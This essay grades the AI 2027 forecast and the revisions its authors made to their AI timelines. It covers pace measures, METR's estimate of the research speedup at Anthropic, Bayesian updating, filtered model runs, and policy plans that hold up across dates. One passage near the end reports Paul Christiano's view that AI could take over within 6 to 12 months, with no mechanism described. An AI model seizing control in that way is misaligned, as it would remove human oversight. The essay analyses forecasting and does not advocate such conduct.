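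How impressive this is depends on how many other people tried. Suppose 200 people had written five-year scenarios in 2021, each with a 1% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and people would now be reading that scenario. Nobody has graded the forgotten ones. Another famous forecast, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, had a less striking result when it was graded in *Situational Awareness* (2026). Of its eight main predictions, three were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were unsettled or too early to judge.

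Luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Few people wrote anything so detailed about AI in 2021, and getting 19 claims right by chance would take a lot of luck. But the claims are not fully independent. Someone who correctly guessed that language models would keep improving and become popular products would get many of the others right too. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was working out the obvious next steps for existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He also recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the essay was about right when he posted it. The essay may therefore be better evidence that insiders understood where AI was going than that Kokotajlo had unusual foresight.

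*AI 2027* is a fairer test because the forecast was famous within weeks of its publication, before people knew how it would turn out.

### Grading the first year

The first outside check of AI 2027 came six months after the scenario was published. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario. Commenters were less impressed, because the predictions looked only four or five months ahead, so a one-month delay meant that progress was about a fifth slower than predicted.

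Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did a fuller assessment in February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they calculated a pace, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading companies reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI took until October. The increase took about six months instead of two or three, which is a pace of roughly 0.4.

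| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run | Grows substantially | Probably no larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |

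Combining the measures gave a pace of about 65%, but the result depended on how they were combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept up with the story, but they considered it a poor guide to the pace of AI progress.

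The same measure could receive very different grades. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that accompanied *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. On SWE-bench, the October check had put Claude Opus 4.1 at about 80% in August because it included scores from models that made many attempts in parallel. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model's ordinary score of 74.5%.

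By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, up from 65%. Part of the increase came from a change in what the forecasters graded. They dropped the mid-2025 benchmarks, where the story had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. But some of the improvement was real. For instance, the leading AI company's revenue had moved further ahead of the story's prediction.

The story's non-numerical predictions held up well at first. As predicted, AI agents appeared in mid-2025, struggled to attract ordinary users and quickly became important in programming. One early error was overstating the leading American company's lead over its domestic rivals. OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the story, but the forecasters judged that the real leader was at most about two months ahead.

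The scenario's predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges its best AI researchers into one national project and sends most new chips to a single site. The forecasters found no sign of this, although China's share of the world's computing power was probably close to the 12% they had predicted. Another benchmark comparison put Chinese models about four months behind, not far from the six months in the scenario. The scenario also gives OpenBrain better security than the forecasters thought any real company had.

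They called their forecast of public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase. They suspected the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who replace a measure after it gives a bad result make their grades less trustworthy. As in 2021, the clearest misses were about governments and the public rather than the technology.

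### From a pace to a date

A pace seems to offer a simple way of updating the story's dates. If reality moves at a constant fraction of the story's speed, then

months from April 2025 = months in the story / pace

In the story, OpenBrain has an automated coder in January 2027, after 21 months, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year, after about 33 months.

| Pace | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
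|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same range for 65%, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff.

This method assumes that whatever made 2025 slower than expected will slow every later stage by the same proportion. At 65% of the story's pace, its one-year takeoff would last 18 months. There is no good reason to expect this, because the length of a takeoff depends mainly on how well AI chooses experiments and how quickly good ideas run out, and a disappointing SWE-bench score in 2025 is little evidence about either.

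Kokotajlo didn't fully accept the stretched version. In February his median for automated coding was 2029, later than the adjusted date of mid-2028, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year instead of two. By April he had moved his coding median to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the grading.

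The early predictions also do little to distinguish the fast view from slower ones. Commenters on the October check pointed out that even a firm sceptic of *AI 2027* would probably have predicted similar benchmark scores for the summer of 2025. One commenter largely agreed with the story until January 2027, when Agent-2 comes close to running AI research without people. That commenter saw this as a jump and everything before it as ordinary extrapolation, so a forecaster could get the first two years right and still be wrong about the jump.

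### The research speedup, behind and then ahead

The measure closest to that jump is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, it was progressing at only 17% of the predicted pace, by far the slowest of the main measures.

Most of that shortfall arose because the forecasters, after writing the story, lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. As an invented example, suppose the story has AI's contribution rising from 20% to 50% over a given period, but it actually rises from 5% to 25%. Measured from the story's starting point, AI's contribution has risen by only 5 of the predicted 30 percentage points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from its true starting point, it has risen by 20 points, or 67% of that pace. The 17% figure makes progress look almost stalled because it counts the lower starting point as slower growth.

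In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. They considered this five months ahead of the story, reversing the group's earlier verdict. Less than three months before, the chance of such a speedup was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

The size of the lead is less certain than the headline suggests. *AI 2027* gives speeds for algorithmic progress alone, which it treats as half of all progress. If the other half continues at its normal speed, an overall speedup of 1.7 means algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, since the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. The table applies this conversion to METR's central estimate and to the lower and higher values that METR said would not surprise it, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration in each case.

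| Anthropic's pace, compared with the past | Overall speedup due to AI | Equivalent speedup of algorithms | When the story reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | Around January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.3 | Between January and March 2027 |

METR's data ended in late October 2026. Counting from then, actual progress is two or three months ahead of the scenario at METR's central estimate and more than six months behind it at the low end of METR's range. The central estimate would give a lead of about five months only if Anthropic had already reached this speed in late summer.

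The February and November grades also used different evidence, with the first based on the forecasters' own judgement of how much AI was helping and the second on METR's estimates. AI was clearly helping more by November, but the change of method probably accounts for some of the swing from far behind to well ahead.

Other evidence from the same month points the other way. Naam also compared OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons with those in *AI 2027*, which at 80% reliability were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the story's horizons are for tidy test tasks like METR's, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expected horizons on real work to be about a third as long. The error in their graph may also have widened the gap. But even after adjusting for the type of task, the story's horizons are more than 30 times as long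 as the companies'.

If both findings are roughly right, *AI 2027* was wrong about how closely research speedup depends on reliability. In the scenario, research speeds up this much only when AI can work reliably on very long tasks. In reality, AI seems to have brought much of the speedup while still failing at many short tasks, perhaps because researchers found ways to use large numbers of unreliable agents. Progress would then be ahead of the scenario on research speedup and far behind it on reliability, so no single pace could describe both.

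Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why results had differed so much from their model's predictions, but they still moved their forecasts most of the way back to the original scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility.

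The story's next predictions are much harder to meet than its early ones. By March 2027, OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI, making its overall progress 2.5 times as fast. By June, overall progress is more than five times as fast. Another assessment like METR's in mid-2027 could easily distinguish a fivefold speedup from one still near 1.7, even with the same wide margin of error.

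## How a forecast should change when evidence arrives

Forecasters don't have to wait for another assessment like METR's to work out how each possible result should change their minds. The possible changes have to balance. Someone who expects the next piece of evidence to raise their probability on average already has a reason to raise it today. For a milestone *M* and a possible finding *E*,

P(*M*) = P(*E*) × P(*M* given *E*) + P(no *E*) × P(*M* given no *E*)

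so today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. A good forecaster may revise often, but nobody should be able to predict which way the revisions will go on average.

### From 30% to 68%

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the world is "fast", meaning that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027. An outside assessment will soon report whether AI has greatly sped up research at one company. The forecaster thinks it has a 50% chance of finding a large speedup in a fast world and a 10% chance in a slow one. The finding is therefore five times likelier in a fast world, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

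30/70 × 5 = 150/70

Odds of 150 to 70 are a probability of 68%.

If the assessment finds no large speedup, the probability falls to 19%. The забforecaster expects it to find one with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%, so the average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 22% of 68 plus 78% of 19, which equals the original 30%. The most likely result is a modest fall, balanced by a smaller chance of a big rise. Someone who follows the rule perfectly could therefore shift their forecast slightly later in most months and occasionally much earlier.

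In April 2026, the AI Futures Project noted that some researchers at AI companies expected automated coding by 2029. It argued that this was some evidence for that date, because the absence of such researchers would be a good reason to doubt it.

The rule against predictable changes applies to probabilities, but a median date can drift predictably even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose a milestone has a 13% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, which puts the median about five years away. After a year without it, the median is still about five years away, so the date has moved a year later. The forecaster could have predicted that move with 87% confidence. The better way to check for bias is to track a forecaster's probability that a specific event will happen by a fixed date.

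In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, but it had been only somewhat faster than usual. A forecast should equal the average of its possible later values, weighted by their probabilities. If he had given very fast progress a one-in-four chance, seeing it should therefore have raised his forecast from 25% to 55%.

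A reader asked one forecaster whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, whereas METR's latest figure is about 110 days. By spring 2026, Redwood Research had published his revision in the other direction, with an account of where he had been wrong.

### One team's dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later and then earlier. They are easy to misread because the milestone changes along the way.

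| Forecast made | Milestone | Median or probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |

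An Automated Coder is a somewhat easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so Lifland's move from 2030 to 2032 understates how much more pessimistic he had become. A superhuman AI researcher is harder than either, so the shift in 2026 was also larger than the dates suggest.

The biggest move towards later dates came with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The old model's median dates for the superhuman coder were 2027 to 2028, and the new model's was 2032. Kokotajlo told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that his own shift was smaller, more like from 2027 to 2029. The new model conflicted with his intuition that automated coding was at most five years away. He mostly deferred to the model but still gave the intuition some weight.

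### A changed model and changed evidence

The rule for revisions assumes that forecasters have already worked out everything their evidence implies, but nobody does. Most of the December change came from better modelling of how AI helps with research, and new evidence about AI contributed less. The earlier data would have supported the later date if the group had modelled them that way. Similarly, a correction prompted by titotal's critique would have moved the old model's median for the superhuman coder about nine months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

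Correcting an error is a good reason to change a forecast, but the change should not be reported as news about AI. A reader who sees "experts now expect AI later" will assume that progress has been slower than predicted, when in this case the forecasters had mainly improved their calculation.

Forecasters can allow for errors they haven't found. If past corrections have mostly moved the date later, the next one may well do the same, and the forecast should already include the expected shift. In December, for example, Lifland moved his model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

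The next big error was in the other direction. The December dates were later largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before full coding automation. Eleven months later, METR's assessment suggested far more help than the model had assumed. Kokotajlo had told the same reader that he was eager for real data on these early speedups so the group could check the model's predictions against it.

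The April 2026 revision mixed evidence with judgement. The group added METR's enlarged task set and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total change in his forecast.

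He lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. But that model's measured horizon was also part of the evidence for the shorter doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same evidence twice. Both changes could be right if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon implied.

### Overdue or overdone

The group's forecast moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. This reversal isn't a sign of bad forecasting, because revisions should often reverse if they are unpredictable. The three moves in the same direction during 2026 don't prove that the group was slow to react either, because three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time.

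There is better evidence that part of the November change was overdue. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Company staff had also been saying that what they saw internally pointed to short timelines. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. If they thought METR would confirm the staff's claims, they should have changed their forecasts before it did.

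An independent check can reasonably count for more than Anthropic's own claims, since the company benefits when investors expect rapid progress. A forecaster who thought its staff were probably exaggerating had good reason to revise their forecast when METR largely agreed with the staff.

Someone who raises their probability of a fast world from 25% to 60% after seeing new evidence is treating that evidence as 4.5 times more likely in a fast world than in a slow one. It is easier to choose that ratio fairly before knowing the result, and forecasters can commit to a reaction in advance by answering conditional questions. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would predict after various hypothetical evaluation results. One question was how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times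 as fast if AI matched top human researchers on a range of AI research tasks by 2027.

### How doubled progress became a factor of 1.7

The November forecast combined METR's doubled pace with a guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Using METR's more exact figure of 1.9 and adding only AI's share of the increase to the old pace gives nearly the same answer, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

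The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If AI caused only half of a doubling, it would have contributed a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33.

The group compared the 1.7 with *AI 2027* by using its own model to reproduce the scenario's approximate course. The reproduction reached 1.7 around April 2027, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports, which is the basis for the claim that reality was five months ahead. Converting the scenario's own speeds directly gives a date closer to January. Training time probably explains the difference, because a better algorithm has to be used in a training run before it produces a better model.

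In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were somewhat more confident than before. Less than three months later, a speedup occurred that even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the fastest of theirs, had given less than a 4% chance.

The chance was so low partly because an overall speedup of 1.7 requires far more labour uplift than Kokotajlo's estimates implied for early November. At that speedup, algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast, which by Cotra's square-root rule requires a labour uplift of nearly six. Kokotajlo's median coding uplift in August was 2, and at his assumed growth rate it would have reached only about 2.5 by early November. Uplift for research as a whole should have been lower still.

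Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is surprised at the 4% level about once in every 25 predictions, so one such surprise doesn't prove that the model is bad. But this one concerns how much AI speeds up research, which the rest of the model depends on.

### Keeping only the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues responded mainly by filtering their simulations. The model runs many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from an author's distributions. They kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

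This is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule, but the 4% ceiling means that fewer than 400 of 10,000 Kokotajlo runs would have reached 1.7 by then. The surviving runs are also unusual in other ways. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

The group then added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. The predicted dates became later because runs chosen only for their November speed had usually grown even faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, which is itself rapid growth.

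Suppose, for example, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles at regular intervals, and that the superhuman researcher arrives when the speedup reaches 5.

| Speedup in May | Speedup in November | Doubling time of the gain | Speedup reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |

Evidence that AI was already helping in May therefore makes the forecast later, because it makes the later climb less steep.

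### After a model fails

Relying on the few model runs that still fit the evidence is risky. Those runs show what follows if the model is right and the world is one of its extreme cases. But a result to which the model gave a very low probability is also a reason to think the model is wrong.

Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model, which gave the November result a 4% chance. They gave the result a 20% chance if the model was wrong in some important way. After seeing it, their confidence in the model should be

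(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 44%

If the surviving runs give a 95% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, they contribute 42 percentage points to the overall forecast. The rest depends on how likely this person thinks that outcome is if the model is wrong, which can't be estimated by running the model. A 35% chance in that case makes the total 62%, and a 15% chance makes it 50%.

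How AI produced the speedup also matters. In the surviving runs, AI has good research taste, so it is close to replacing researchers. But if Anthropic's researchers got their speedup from large numbers of unreliable coding agents, AI could contribute just as much today while being much further from choosing experiments well.

Lifland and colleagues did not simply adopt the February date. They set the filtered model beside several simpler calculations:

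| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, using the November speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
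| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

In a simple model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence is about a year away if AI's improvement of its own software keeps accelerating without more chips.

The research-taste calculation gives September when it allows for uncertainty in its inputs and July when it doesn't. Its forecast is slower than the filtered model's because it usually starts from a lower level of taste and leaves out any further speedup from automation. The two dates for research uplift differ for the same reason as in the May example. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, its contribution must have grown very steeply since, and the date is July. The staff's own reports, if accurate, imply gentler growth and a date of December.

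Using several models reduces the error when one of them is wrong, and the spread between their dates, about 16 months here, is a rough measure of uncertainty. But most of these methods draw on evidence from Anthropic, so if that evidence is misleading, most of the dates will be wrong together. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also extrapolated the company's automation data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, but his result isn't independent evidence because it relies on the same data.

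### Uncertainty that no model contains

Forecasters usually adjust the model's output by hand to account for factors it leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland raised the upper end of his 80% interval for the Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085; the lower end was mid-2027. In August 2026 Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by 2035 from the model's nearly 90% to 80%.

These adjustments mostly allowed for delay, which is reasonable because a complicated project can run late in many ways. But Lifland's experience in 2025 and 2026 shows that unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. A forecaster who only ever lengthens the late tail assumes they know the direction of their errors. Lifland did adjust the other way for takeoff, by raising the chance of a fast one.

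The November forecast excludes deliberate slowdowns. They need separate treatment because evidence that makes superhuman AI researchers seem imminent can also make companies or governments more likely to delay their development. The overall probability of a 2027 arrival then rises by less than the probability conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

### Reasons to move less

Mowshowitz collected other reactions to the METR report in November. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project could be the difference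 between 45% and 55%, which the outcome in 2027 could not settle.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a more basic objection. He had largely endorsed METR's findings but became less comfortable doing so. He points out that METR's report is about automating AI research, whereas people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to an AI that matches experts at everything. The report contains no evidence about that step.

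The group's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends heavily on the step from a superhuman researcher to this broader AI. Suppose an author gives a 65% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. Together, these imply about a 77% chance that the broader AI follows by the end of 2027 if the researcher arrives that year. Someone who accepts the 65% but gives the second step only a 30% chance would put Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 at about 20%.

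Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers as productive as the 1.7 requires. He had calculated earlier that an AI contribution of about 1.6 would take a sevenfold labour uplift. But if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, he argues, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. His figure fits a rule in which output grows with the square root of headcount, because people duplicate one another's work:

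labour uplift = 1 / √(share of staff kept)

Keeping 2% of the staff corresponds to an uplift of about 7. OpenAI asked its researchers how much headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that keeping 60% of the staff corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. He expects the true uplift to be higher, but not by much.

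The OpenAI answers are a useful check on Anthropic's polls, because people may exaggerate less when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster AI makes them. But the OpenAI question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, which was already helping researchers, so the answers understate the total benefit of AI. They are a fairer measure of the gain since late 2025.

Tadepalli's other evidence is Google DeepMind's return to the front with its Gemini 4 models. If a company's private AI were now the main source of its progress, a company with weaker private models should have fallen further behind. Google's large supply of chips could explain how it caught up, and Tadepalli accepts that a gap in unreleased models probably remains. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes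 from tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic's redactions make most of this hard to settle. METR had access to the redacted material, but acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The February 2027 date comes from filtering on the 1.7 figure. According to 凤凰网, the AI Futures Project noted that this figure has much less public support than the 1.9 figure.

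Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", a complaint that the rule for revisions can test. Anyone who shortened their timeline by a year because of METR's report should be able to name a result that would have lengthened it, and should have lengthened it at least a little when OpenAI published its survey.

### Plans for 2027 and for 2035

A planner who followed every revision would have relaxed in December 2025 and become alarmed in November 2026. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would leave, or if it assumes a 2027 arrival and has no fallback. CFG, a European think tank, similarly recommends testing which policies hold up across a range of possible futures.

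Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for AI safety. It could spend all its money on emergency measures, such as inspecting the leading companies' unreleased models now. It could instead train specialists and build a regulator over several years, or it could do some of both. The scores below are invented and are out of ten. The last two columns use the 30% and 68% from the example at the start.

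| Plan | Automated research in 2027 | Automated research in 2035 | Average at 30% for 2027 | Average at 68% for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency measures | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Slow institution-building | 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Some of both | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

At 30%, slow institution-building is narrowly the best plan. After the evidence arrives it is easily the worst, and a government that had chosen it would have to start again with little time left. The mixed plan is 0.3 points worse than slow institution-building at first, but it is the best of the three afterwards.

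The result depends on the scores. If a half-funded emergency programme achieved nothing, the government would have to bet on one date instead of splitting the money. But many real measures are easier to combine. For example, inspectors who learn to assess unreleased models in 2027 will still have useful experience in 2035, and a law that lets a regulator act on a specified finding imposes little burden in years when nobody reports one.
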